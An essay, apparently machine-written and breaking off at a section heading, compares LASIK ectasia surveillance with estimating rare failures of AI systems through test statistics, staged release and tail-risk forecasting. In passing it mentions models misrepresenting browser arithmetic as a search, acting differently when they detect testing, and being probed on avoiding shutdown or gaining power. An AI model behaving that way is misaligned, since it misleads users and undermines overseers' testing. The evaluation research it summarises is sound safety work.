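# Exclusion criteria and long-term surveillance for rare, late harms: what LASIK eye surgery shows and how far it applies to AI systems

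## LASIK, its rare late complication, and how harms are tracked after approval

LASIK (laser in situ keratomileusis) corrects sight by reshaping the cornea, the clear front part of the eye. A surgeon cuts a thin flap in the cornea, folds it back, removes some of the tissue underneath with an ultraviolet laser and lays the flap down again. Most patients are short-sighted and want to do without glasses, and most of them can afterwards. A few develop ectasia, a progressive thinning and bulging of the cornea that distorts vision and can lead to a corneal transplant. Because ectasia is rare and often appears years after the operation, the trials that regulators use to approve the lasers are unlikely to detect it. Doctors have therefore had to rely on keeping people at high risk from having the operation and monitoring those who do have it. Companies that release AI systems face a similar problem,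 since they too test a product on a limited number of cases for a limited time before releasing it for use in many more.

In *Bilateral Corneal Ectasia 7 Years After Lasik Challenging Fundamental Concepts*, Taneri, Kezirian and colleagues (2022) describe a patient in Germany who developed ectasia despite careful screening. In 2014 a 30-year-old man with moderate short sight asked about laser surgery at a clinic in Münster. The clinic scanned his corneas, found them normal and judged him suitable. He had LASIK at a different clinic, saw very well afterwards and stayed satisfied for several years. In June 2021 he was referred back to Münster because astigmatism (an uneven curve of the cornea, which blurs the image) was increasing in both eyes. New scans showed that both corneas were thinning and bulging forward. In a case like this, the surgeon who operated will go on counting the operation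 as a success unless somebody reports the complication to them.

### How the operation weakens the cornea

A typical cornea is a little over half a millimetre thick. Most of that is stroma, a stack of collagen layers that holds its shape against the pressure of the fluid inside the eye. To correct short sight, the laser has to flatten the centre of the cornea, which it can do only by removing stroma. This removal is called ablation. A stronger correction or a wider treated zone needs a deeper ablation.

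Cutting the flap also weakens the cornea. The flap settles back into place well enough to see through, but its fibres no longer share the load with those beneath, so the tissue under it, the residual stromal bed, has to carry that load. The loss matters more because surgeons cut the flap from the front of the stroma, and the front 40% is stronger than the remaining 60%, according to EyeWiki's *Ectasia After LASIK*.

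In a thin sphere under pressure, the stress in the wall equals the pressure times the radius, divided by twice the wall's thickness. Halving the thickness that carries the load therefore doubles the stress, and the stress rises again if the tissue then stretches and thins. The cornea is not a uniform sphere, so this formula gives only the direction and approximate size of the effect.

*High myopia as a risk factor for post-LASIK ectasia* (Harissi-Dagher, Frimmel and Melki, 2009) gives the measurements for a 39-year-old man who had both eyes treated in June 2002. The thickness of the bed equals the thickness of the cornea minus the flap and the ablation, to within a micron.

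| | Right eye | Left eye |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cornea before surgery (microns) | 542 | 543 |
| Flap | 124 | 153 |
| Ablation | 103 | 95 |
| Residual stromal bed | 314 | 295 |
| Flap and ablation as a share of the cornea | 42% | 46% |
| Vision with glasses after 58 months | 20/200 | 20/25 |

On these figures, stress in the wall rose about 1.7 times in the right eye and 1.8 times in the left, so the left eye should have been at greater risk, but the right eye failed. Ectasia appeared there at 17 months, and by the last visit the man could read with that eye at 20 feet, even with glasses, only what a normal eye reads at 200. The left eye had early signs of ectasia by then but still saw well. Harissi-Dagher and colleagues point to the right eye's more severe short-sightedness, but acknowledge that it may have had an unidentified weakness. The loss of tissue therefore explains why LASIK puts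 corneas at risk, but not which ones fail.

### The undetected early disease

Part of the answer is keratoconus, a disease in which the cornea thins and bulges without any surgery. In its early form it may cause no symptoms and leave the front of the cornea looking regular. Operating on such an eye weakens a cornea that was already beginning to fail. *Multimodal diagnostics for keratoconus and ectatic corneal diseases*, a review of how doctors detect these conditions, treats this hidden form as the main factor in ectasia after laser surgery. The review also describes a 31-year-old woman who had LASIK in her left eye only. Maps of both corneas had been regular beforehand, but the left eye began to deteriorate a year after the operation. Newer tests that combine the cornea's shape with its stiffness later gave a suspicious result for her right eye, which had not been operated on. One patient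 proves little, but we would expect this pattern if both eyes had been susceptible and the operation had triggered the deterioration in the left.

Surgeons missed such eyes partly because the standard map of the 1990s, made by reflecting a set of rings off the front of the cornea, did not show the back, where the first changes may appear. Loureiro, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Ectasia Risk Assessment Before Laser Vision Correction*, think that some of the older cases of ectasia probably arose from disease missed in this way. They attribute ectasia to the weakening effect of the surgery together with the susceptibility of the cornea, and say it can also develop in an eye that seems normal or in a healthy eye from which the surgeon has removed too much tissue. Ectasia sometimes follows laser surgery without a flap, though less often, which fits that account.

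Experts can disagree about the same corneal map. The trade magazine CRSToday asked four surgeons about a man who had LASIK in February 2000, had better than normal vision nine months later, and had ectasia in both eyes at six years. Brian Will thought the map from before the operation looked normal in both eyes, with slight asymmetry in the left. Thomas Tooma saw skewed astigmatism in both and called it the only risk factor, though he acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight.

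How many cases had no warning sign is harder to establish. *Risk Factors in Post-LASIK Corneal Ectasia* examined 42 affected eyes and found no risk factor in nine. Fifteen eyes had deep ablation and only eight had early keratoconus, which does not fit well with the view that hidden disease is the main cause, although the series is small and an eye with no recorded sign may still have had the disease. In *Post LASIK Ectasia*, Rogers and Goins (2012) say that in their own experience the usual explanation is an overlooked abnormal shape or a bed that ended up too thin. They also quote a committee of two professional societies, which concluded in 2005 that ectasia does not necessarily mean the patient was a poor candidate. The profession had an interest in that conclusion, because the committee met after a court had awarded millions of dollars to a young man with ectasia, but the nine eyes with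 no identified risk factor lend the conclusion some support.

### Approval in the United States, and the first reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the lasers used in LASIK as high-risk devices, and a manufacturer needs premarket approval to sell one. The manufacturer runs a clinical study with the agency's permission and submits the results. A panel of outside experts advises the agency, which decides whether to approve the device. If it does, it also approves the labelling, which sorts the known dangers by what a surgeon should do about them. A contraindication is a condition in which the surgeon should not give the treatment. A warning means the surgeon should weigh risk against benefit for the individual patient, and a precaution identifies a group in whom the treatment has not been shown to be safe and effective.

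The FDA first approved a laser for LASIK on 30 July 1998. The approval went to Photomed, the company of Pennsylvania surgeon Frederic Kremer, and covered a single machine. The FDA's summary of the evidence, republished by Innolitics, describes a study of 2,482 eyes in about 1,320 people. Two surgeons did all the operations at Kremer's centre, beginning in May 1993. The study was designed on the assumption that results would be stable by six months, when the main analysis took place. The last scheduled visit was at one year. At six months, 88.4% of eyes had 20/40 vision or better without glasses.

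The summary lists glare, halos, infection, haze and even anxiety among the possible adverse effects, but it does not include ectasia or give a rate for it. It does address the structural danger, by naming keratoconus and corneas too thin for the planned correction as contraindications and by warning about ablating too close to the inner surface of the cornea.

The name had appeared in print before the approval. *Iatrogenic keratectasia after laser in situ keratomileusis* (Seiler, Koufala and Richter, 1998), published in the May–June 1998 issue of the *Journal of Refractive Surgery* after the advisory panel had met, described three eyes whose corneas had steepened between one and eight months after LASIK and then got rapidly worse. All three had been very short-sighted, needing corrections of 10 to 13.5 dioptres (the unit of lens power), which was within the range the FDA was about to approve.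 The surgeons had used two lasers and two cutting instruments, so a fault in one machine was unlikely to be the cause. Seiler and colleagues advised leaving a bed of at least 250 microns. They based that figure on biomechanical reasoning, since three cases were too few to establish a safe thickness. Both eyes in the table above met that minimum.

These first cases developed quickly and in extreme eyes, probably because LASIK was still new in 1998. An eye that would fail in the seventh year after surgery had hardly had time to do so.

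Post-market surveillance is the systematic collection of evidence about a product's harms once it is in use. According to the FDA's account of LASIK oversight, the Medical Device Reporting regulation requires manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals and outpatient surgical centres, to report harms. The FDA can also gather evidence directly. In April 2008, almost ten years after the first LASIK approval, it held a public advisory panel to hear from LASIK patients. That September it opened a docket where anyone could file comments, which stayed open until November 2010.

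### Trials, reports and registries

The sources of evidence differ mainly in whether they count the people who were not harmed and in how long monitoring continues.

A premarket trial enrols selected people and examines them on fixed dates. Researchers know how many people or eyes were exposed, so they can use that number as the denominator to turn a count of harms into a rate. They can record only the harms that appear during the trial's follow-up window, which was one year in the Kremer study.

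A spontaneous report is an account of a suspected harm that a clinic, a company or a user sends in. These reports can arrive however late the harm appears, but they don't show how many people were exposed to the same risk. Published case reports and collections of them have the same weakness. In 2003, researchers polled eye surgeons on three internet bulletin boards, looking for ectasia in patients with no identifiable risk factor. They reported in CRSToday (2005) that they had found a significant number. All of those corneas had been thicker than 500 microns, with calculated beds above 250, so following the 250-micron rule doesn't guarantee safety. But nobody had counted the similar eyes that did well, so the failure rate for such eyes could be one in a thousand operations or one in a hundred thousand.

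A registry enrols everyone who receives a product, harmed or not, and records what happens to them. Like a trial, it can show how often a harm occurs among everyone treated, and it can do so over many years. It is also expensive, and patients move away or stop coming. Without a registry, doctors may be unable to investigate a late harm, as happened with a patient whom Rogers and Goins treated in Iowa. She had LASIK elsewhere in 2001 and a second procedure on her right eye in 2002, and arrived with ectasia about a decade later. Her original corneal maps and surgical records were unavailable, so her doctors could not check whether she should have been refused surgery. A partial-thickness corneal transplant restored her vision to 20/25 without glasses.

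A signal is a pattern in any of these data that suggests a harm before anyone has established the cause, such as the three eyes Seiler reported. Turning a signal into a rate also requires a denominator, the number of eyes treated. Published rates of ectasia range thirtyfold, from 0.02% to 0.6%, according to Loureiro and colleagues. Improvements in screening over the years explain some of that range, but hardly all of it.

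### What counts as a rare failure of an AI system

The analogy between ectasia and AI comes from outside ophthalmology. It doesn't have the backing of ophthalmologists who wrote about ectasia, so its terms need to be chosen with some care.

Here, a rare failure of a deployed AI system means a harm to a user or third party that affects a small fraction of uses or users, say fewer than one in a thousand, and that testing before release either missed or could not measure. Some failures are rare per use, such as a chatbot giving a dangerous answer to a medical question or a software agent deleting a customer's database. These are naturally counted per use, but a low rate per use can still produce many failures. If the chance of failure is one in a million per use and the system handles a hundred million uses a day, about a hundred failures will occur every day. The chance that one person meets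 at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure per use. For someone who uses the system ten times a day for a year, that chance is 0.36%, or roughly one user in 275. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be. Someone who keeps asking the same kind of question may meet the same failure repeatedly, while most people never see it.

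Other harms build up slowly in a user. A person may come to depend on a companion chatbot, drift into a delusion that the chatbot keeps confirming, or lose a skill by leaving it to an AI system. There may be no single bad use to count, because each conversation could seem acceptable to a reviewer who read it alone. The rate of these harms has to be calculated per person followed over time. A company that stores every conversation without linking those of the same person could be unable to find the harm.

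Ectasia does not fit neatly into either category. The patient has one exposure, on a known date, and the damage then develops unseen. Perhaps the closest match in AI is a program written by an AI system with a security flaw that no test catches and an intruder exploits three years later. The break-in results from a single use of the AI system, but only someone still monitoring the program would connect the two.

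The two questions are how much of the medical method worked for LASIK, where each operation had a date and each patient had a chart, and how much of it still works when the product is software. The laser the FDA approved in 1998 was the same machine Kremer had tested, serial number KEA940202. An AI company, by contrast, can replace the model behind a product's name in the time Kremer's study took to reach its six-month visit.

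## Working out what a test before release cannot detect

The FDA still approves LASIK lasers on one-year trials, some of them much smaller than Kremer's. On 5 March 2025 it approved Alcon's WaveLight EX500 laser for use with a new scanner, Sightmap. The scanner measures the shape of the cornea, the length of the eye and the way the whole eye bends light. Software then builds a model of that eye and calculates where the laser should remove tissue.

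According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), surgeons at nine US sites treated both eyes of 168 patients. In this single-arm study, every patient had the new treatment, and the researchers compared each eye only with its condition before surgery. They scheduled seven visits over 12 months, and 163 patients came to the last one.

The protocol set a maximum rate for each of four kinds of harm. It called for judging the rates once the eyes' focus had stopped changing, which turned out to be at three months.

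| Harm | Maximum rate | Eyes at 3 months | Eyes at any visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of two or more lines on the eye chart, with glasses | 5% | 0 of 330 | 4 of 336 |
| Vision worse than 20/40 with glasses | 1% | 0 of 329 | 0 of 335 |
| Astigmatism up by more than 2 dioptres | 5% | 0 of 330 | 0 of 336 |
| Serious eye event unrelated to the flap | 1% | 0 of 330 | 4 of 336 |

The four eyes with serious events belonged to three patients, and all the events came after the three-month mark. One patient had a retinal tear in each eye on day 167. Another had clouding of the cornea on day 213 and reduced vision on day 250, and a third had reduced vision on day 336. The study attributed none of these events to the device, and all three patients recovered. The rate of serious events was zero at three months but 1.2% over the whole year (four of 336 eyes), which would have slightly exceeded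 the 1% limit if the limit had covered the whole year. The higher rate is weak evidence against the laser, because short-sighted people also get retinal tears without surgery, and a study with one arm cannot show how many of these events would have happened anyway.

The laser also far exceeded its effectiveness targets. At three months, every eye in the analysis saw 20/40 or better without glasses, against a target of 85%. The targets come from guidance that the FDA wrote in 1996 and now describes as a "minimal bar". The agency says it judged the laser against other recent approvals instead.

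Unlike the 1998 summary, this one lists ectasia among the possible adverse effects, but its table of events in the study records no cases. The agency notes that the study did not evaluate the duration of the effect beyond 12 months, "which is typical for refractive laser studies to support PMA [premarket approval] approval". This remark is about how long the correction lasts, but the same cut-off applies to harms.

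### What zero events prove

Suppose that a harm strikes each case independently with probability p. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95 in 100 trials of this size would have recorded at least one event.

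For 330 eyes the bound is 3/330, or about 0.9%. But a patient's two eyes share the same genes, age and usually surgeon, so they are not independent. If they always failed together, the trial would have only 165 independent cases and the bound would be about 1.8%. The right figure is probably between the two.

Loureiro and colleagues give a range of published ectasia rates, 0.02% to 0.6%, that lies entirely below both bounds. Finding no cases in the study is therefore no evidence that this laser causes less ectasia than others, or even that it doesn't cause several times more. The evidence is weaker still for the patients who lose the most tissue. Only 25 eyes in the study needed a correction of 8 to 9 dioptres, and zero events in 25 eyes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. The FDA approved the laser for that range because it had results for at least 20 eyes in each one-dioptre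 band.

### The chance of seeing one case of ectasia

The rule of three bounds only the rate of harms that appear during follow-up. A trial needs enough patients and enough time to have a good chance of recording a late harm. If p is the share of patients who will ever develop ectasia and F is the fraction of those cases that appear before the trial ends, the chance of seeing at least one case among n patients is 1 − (1 − pF)ⁿ.

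Optical Express, a chain of laser eye clinics, has reported ectasia in about 0.079% of its patients, with onset after an average of 44.5 months. At that rate, a group of 168 patients followed indefinitely would have a 12% chance of including a case.

A 12-month trial does worse, but how much worse depends on the spread of onset times, which can't be worked out from an average alone. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, in which a patient who will develop ectasia but hasn't yet has the same chance of developing it each month. With a mean of 44.5 months, F is then 1 − e^(−12/44.5), or 24%. The chance of observing a case during the trial falls to about 3%, and a 95% chance would require about 16,000 patients. The table gives results under different assumptions.

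| Assumption | Cases appearing within 12 months | Chance of a case among 168 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate 0.079%, exponential onset | 24% | 3% | 16,000 |
| Same rate, few early cases (gamma distribution, shape 2, same mean) | 10% | 1% | 37,000 |
| Same rate, half of all cases in the first year | 50% | 6% | 7,600 |
| Rate 0.02%, exponential onset | 24% | 0.8% | 63,000 |
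| Rate 0.6%, exponential onset | 24% | 21% | 2,100 |

The second row may be more accurate than the first, since a weakened cornea presumably takes time to stretch. But all three eyes that Seiler described in 1998 had begun to steepen within eight months. The true average delay may also be longer than 44.5 months, because a clinic can only average the cases that have already appeared. These uncertainties don't change the conclusion much, since even in the most favourable row the trial would miss ectasia about four times in five.

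Longer follow-up helps, but not enough by itself. Under the exponential assumption, following 168 patients for five years would raise the chance of seeing a case from 3% to 9%, and a 95% chance would still require about 5,100 patients.

A single case would not have told the FDA much either. One patient in 168 is 0.6%, more than seven times the Optical Express rate, so the trial would have greatly exaggerated the harm instead of suggesting that it did not exist. Comparing two lasers is even harder. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 30,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate from 0.079%, and it would have to follow them all until every case had appeared.

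### Why the FDA accepts small trials

A trial of 16,000 patients would be 95 times the size of Alcon's. With the same number of patients per site, it would need about 850 sites. It would also delay the product, and surgeons would meanwhile keep using older equipment that may be worse. Even trials of ordinary size take years. *Comparison of Zeiss MEL90 and Alcon WaveLight EX500 Excimer Lasers* (2025) gives the history of the MEL90, a competing laser that Zeiss first showed in 2013. Its US trials ran from 2019 to 2023, and it was approved there in December 2024, long after surgeons in other countries had adopted it.

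The better argument is experience with these lasers. The FDA approved the first WaveLight laser in 2003, and Alcon has sold the third generation, the EX500, in more than 50 countries. Ectasia depends on how much tissue a laser removes and from which cornea, and the 2025 device is like earlier ones in that respect. The FDA did not send the application to its panel of outside experts because it judged that the panel had already reviewed substantially the same information.

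But the earlier trials cannot supply the missing evidence on ectasia. The main trials of the MEL90 and the first WaveLight laser together covered 1,064 patients. If we add Alcon's 168 and assume that everyone completed a year of follow-up, the exponential assumption gives about a 20% chance that these trials would record a case. Follow-up was also incomplete. In the WaveLight trial for mixed astigmatism, only 111 of 162 eyes had a six-month result. We can take reassurance from experience about a late harm only if somebody has counted that harm among the thousands of people treated after approval.

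The scanner is the new part of the 2025 device and has the shortest record. The FDA's account of the probable benefits mentions that doctors may use the scanner's data to screen out patients who should not have surgery. If the scanner missed early keratoconus more often than older instruments do, the resulting cases of ectasia would appear years later, and doctors could not have predicted them from two decades of experience with the laser. A trial of 168 patients is a reasonable way to find out whether the laser corrects sight and whether anything goes badly wrong in the first year, but it provides almost no evidence on ectasia. Approval on this basis therefore makes sense only if someone follows a much larger number of patients afterwards.

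### Clean test runs of an AI system

The rule of three applies unchanged to software. For a chatbot, a run is one prompt (the user's message) and its response. If a company tries a million prompts and sees no dangerous response, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a million, as long as the prompts are a random sample of what users will send.

By mid-2025, however, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a rate of three in a million would mean 7,500 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the product would fail less than once a day, the company would need 7.5 billion test runs without a failure, as many as the messages its users send in three days.

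Companies write many test prompts by hand or generate them with another model, and they choose others from past conversations because those prompts were difficult or had already caused trouble. Test prompts are therefore not a random sample of use, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that this makes such tests less informative about how often a behaviour will occur in ordinary use. Choosing hard prompts is still sensible because it finds failures that a random sample would take far too long to reach. But a clean result on them does not show how the model will respond to the kinds of prompt that nobody thought to include, and a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

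A test also samples only some of a model's possible responses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal ninety-nine times and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took one answer to each request, always using the model's most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Wording also affected the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the same model had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer, which rose to 28% after an innocent rephrasing. The percentages will differ for larger and newer models,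 but a tester who tries each request once, in one wording, can miss harmful answers from any of them.

OpenAI's remedy is to test new models on real conversations. Its researchers take a conversation that users had with an earlier model, delete the last response and have the new model write another. A second model then grades the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad responses to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, which the company can check afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

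The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, and the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they expect to be able to reduce. They also found that, over all 20 categories, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The method did better where rates changed by half or more, predicting the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

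Sample size again limits the detection of rare harms. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The sample also has its own exclusion criteria. The main study left out business customers, outside developers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let the company use their data. The researchers replace only one response in each conversation, so the follow-up window is a single reply. They found that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their estimates, but neither method would detect a harm that builds up in one user over months.

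### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A tester can learn from a safe response if they can measure how close it came to being a bad one. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A query's "elicitation probability" is their term for the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The method has five steps.

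1. Draw a test set of, say, 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query. One way is to draw many responses and count the bad ones. A cheaper way is to calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful response.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
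4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions these points will lie close to a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. The score there is −(log n + b)/a. Converted back into a probability, it is the forecast for the riskiest query among n.

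Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent, ignoring its minus sign, shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The method therefore forecasts that the worst of 100,000 queries will lead to a failure about 1.7% of the time, or once in 60 attempts, even though the worst query in a test set of 1,000 does so only once in 10,000.

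Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000, and compared them with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For the riskiest query, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, against about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 50 times is still large, though most of the probabilities were tiny. Forecasts improved with larger test sets, and those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of mistake, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

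They got similar results with a different kind of risk. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, like those a developer might use to make a model act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their estimates of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

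The forecast depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can change it noticeably. It also assumes that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries, but people who want to misuse a model change their approach when an attempt fails. Jones and colleagues tested the method over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT use is a 2.5-million-fold increase.

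*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) raises a more basic objection. The line describes only the kinds of query in the test set. If use includes a rare kind that behaves quite differently, and the test set happens to contain none of it, the forecast can be far too low, and a better way of drawing the line won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic, measuring risk as the chance of an offensive first word. It underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tried. Jones and colleagues probably saw fewer underestimates partly because they generated all the queries about a given substance from one instruction, which would make rare kinds less likely to appear.

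LASIK has the same difficulty. Researchers could measure how far each cornea in a trial has moved towards ectasia and extrapolate from the worst ten. But if most of the eyes that fail have hidden keratoconus, and one patient in a thousand has it, a trial of 168 patients has only about a 15% chance of including even one such patient. If it includes none, measuring the corneas more precisely would not show how diseased ones will behave.

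Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train the model further so that its highest risks fall on the line, which makes forecasts from a small test set more accurate. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error of the forecast to about a third, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 groups of prompts held out of training. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training also needs a large set of prompts that already contains the rare kinds. They warn that a model trained against a measure of risk may learn to score well on it without becoming safer.

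Angell and colleagues address a more practical obstacle, the thousands of responses needed to estimate a small elicitation probability. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, draw responses from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how much less likely it is in the original. If a harmful response has a probability of one in ten in the altered model and one in 10,000 in the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Five hundred draws will contain about 50 such responses, which add up to 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 gives the original probability of one in 10,000. The technique needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain repetition, but it requires a second model to judge which responses are harmful and access to the tested model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. So far the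 researchers have applied it only to single questions, and only to models that answer without reasoning first.

### Staged release as a longer trial

No affordable test is as large as real use, so a company can treat the first part of that use as a test. In a staged release, it gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for failures and increases the share only if the results are good. *CARE* (2026) describes a small example, a system for updating AI agents that handle customer service. A new version first goes through a fixed set of simulated conversations, and an automated inspection then checks the transcripts for bad cases. Finally, the new version is compared with the current one on live traffic before it takes over.

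If a share f of all traffic goes to the new version for d days without a failure, the rule of three puts the expected number of failures per day after full release below 3/(f × d), with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the product's total traffic. It is 300 failures a day after one day without failures at 1% of traffic, about 43 after a week at 1%, and about four after a week at 10%. These bounds assume that the company notices every failure. If it notices one in ten, they are ten times higher.

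Staging also makes forecasts like those Jones and colleagues proposed more believable. The queries come from real users, and expanding from 1% of traffic to all of it is only a hundredfold increase, which is within the range Jones and colleagues tested. They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during use to estimate how much longer a release can continue at low risk.

The old and new versions should run at the same time, however. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over one model's lifetime than between successive models, perhaps partly because the company had changed its instructions to the model during that time. A company that only compared this month's failures with last month's could easily attribute a change to the wrong cause.

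People also change how they use a product after the stage ends. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many different tasks. A week-long stage will include few of those later uses.

Adding users does not make up for a lack of time either. Suppose a harm from a companion chatbot took as long to develop as ectasia, with the same exponential distribution and a mean of 44.5 months. A one-month stage would end with about 98% of the cases still to come, whether a thousand people took part or a hundred million.

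## Writing exclusion criteria and checking that they work

Even when a trial cannot show how often ectasia will occur, surgeons can refuse to operate on the patients most likely to develop it. The first rules for excluding patients came from a handful of cases and from reasoning about how much tissue a cornea can lose. Surgeons have since added scores, scanners and machine-learning programs, and researchers have tested several of these on eyes whose outcomes they already knew.

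### The contraindications on a current label

The FDA's summary for the laser it approved in March 2025 lists ten contraindications. *Laser-Assisted In Situ Keratomileusis (LASIK) Lasers* (2022), the agency's draft guide to what manufacturers should tell patients, explains the reasons for most of them. The table sorts the ten by main reason.

| Main reason | Contraindications |
| --- | --- |
| The operation could cause or worsen ectasia | Keratoconus or signs of it; a calculated residual bed under 250 microns |
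| The cornea may heal badly or break down | Weakened immune system, including autoimmune and connective tissue disease; uncontrolled diabetes |
| The operation could aggravate an existing eye problem | Severe dry eye; recurrent erosion of the cornea's surface; active infection or inflammation; recent herpes infection of the eye or damage from an old one |
| The patient's prescription may be changing | Pregnancy or nursing |
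| Nobody knows whether the operation is safe | Uncontrolled glaucoma |

Some conditions belong in more than one row. Uncontrolled diabetes both slows healing and makes a prescription fluctuate. For uncontrolled glaucoma, the label cites only a lack of evidence, but the draft guide adds a mechanism: cutting the flap raises the pressure in an eye where it is already too high. So doctors have a good reason to expect harm but no measured rate.

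Alcon's trial could not have supplied that rate, because it excluded everyone with glaucoma, controlled or not. The draft guide treats controlled glaucoma only as a warning, so a surgeon who operates on such a patient relies on evidence from people who did not have the disease. The trial also excluded people who had suspected keratoconus, had previously had corneal surgery or were taking certain medicines, including steroids. These exclusions protected the participants, but they mean that the trial's low rate of harm applies only to patients who would have qualified for the trial.

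Only two of the ten contraindications are aimed mainly at ectasia. A surgeon can calculate whether the bed will be thinner than 250 microns, but must judge whether a cornea shows signs "suggestive of keratoconus". Most later work on screening has tried to replace that judgement with a number. The draft guide ranks other suspected causes lower, listing a family history of corneal thinning and a habit of rubbing the eyes as precautions.

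### Scoring the risk

Surgeons began with topography, which maps the front of the cornea. An ordinary astigmatic cornea produces a symmetrical bow-tie pattern, while keratoconus usually makes the lower half steeper than the upper. Yaron Rabinowitz and Peter McDonnell introduced a measure of this difference in 1989, and a value above 1.4 dioptres became a common sign of suspected keratoconus.

But ectasia kept appearing in eyes with normal maps. Surgeons noticed that many of these patients were young, had thin corneas or had needed strong corrections. In 2008 Bradley Randleman and colleagues combined these observations in the Ectasia Risk Score System, which adds points for five variables. The table uses the version in Chan, Saad and colleagues (2018), *Analysis of cases and accuracy of 3 risk scoring systems*.

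| Points | Map of the cornea | Residual bed (microns) | Age | Corneal thickness (microns) | Short sight (dioptres) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Abnormal | Under 240 | – | Under 450 | Over 14 |
| 3 | Steep lower half or skewed bow tie | 240–259 | 18–21 | 451–480 | Over 12, up to 14 |
| 2 | – | 260–279 | 22–25 | 481–510 | Over 10, up to 12 |
| 1 | Uneven bow tie | 280–299 | 26–29 | – | Over 8, up to 10 |
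| 0 | Normal | 300 or more | 30 or over | Over 510 | 8 or less |

A total of 2 or less means low risk, 3 means moderate risk, and 4 or more means high risk. An abnormal map alone puts an eye in the high-risk group. Younger patients get more points because keratoconus usually emerges in the teens and twenties, so their corneas may not show the disease yet.

Six years later, Marcony Santhiago and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, percent tissue altered (PTA), for eyes with normal maps:

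PTA = (flap thickness + ablation depth) ÷ corneal thickness × 100

They set the danger threshold at 40%. The same ablation uses up a larger share of a thin cornea than of a thick one, and the measure accounts for this. Both eyes of the 39-year-old man whose measurements appeared earlier were over the threshold, at 42% and 46%.

One of Chan's patients shows how the two methods work. He was 40, needed a correction of 3.65 dioptres in his right eye and had a cornea 495 microns thick. The surgeon planned a flap of 110 microns and an ablation of 55, leaving a bed of 330. PTA was (110 + 55) ÷ 495, or 33.3%, well below the cutoff. On the risk score he got two points for the thin cornea and one for an uneven bow-tie pattern, which made him a moderate risk. He developed ectasia in both eyes three years later.

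### Scanners, air puffs and machine learning

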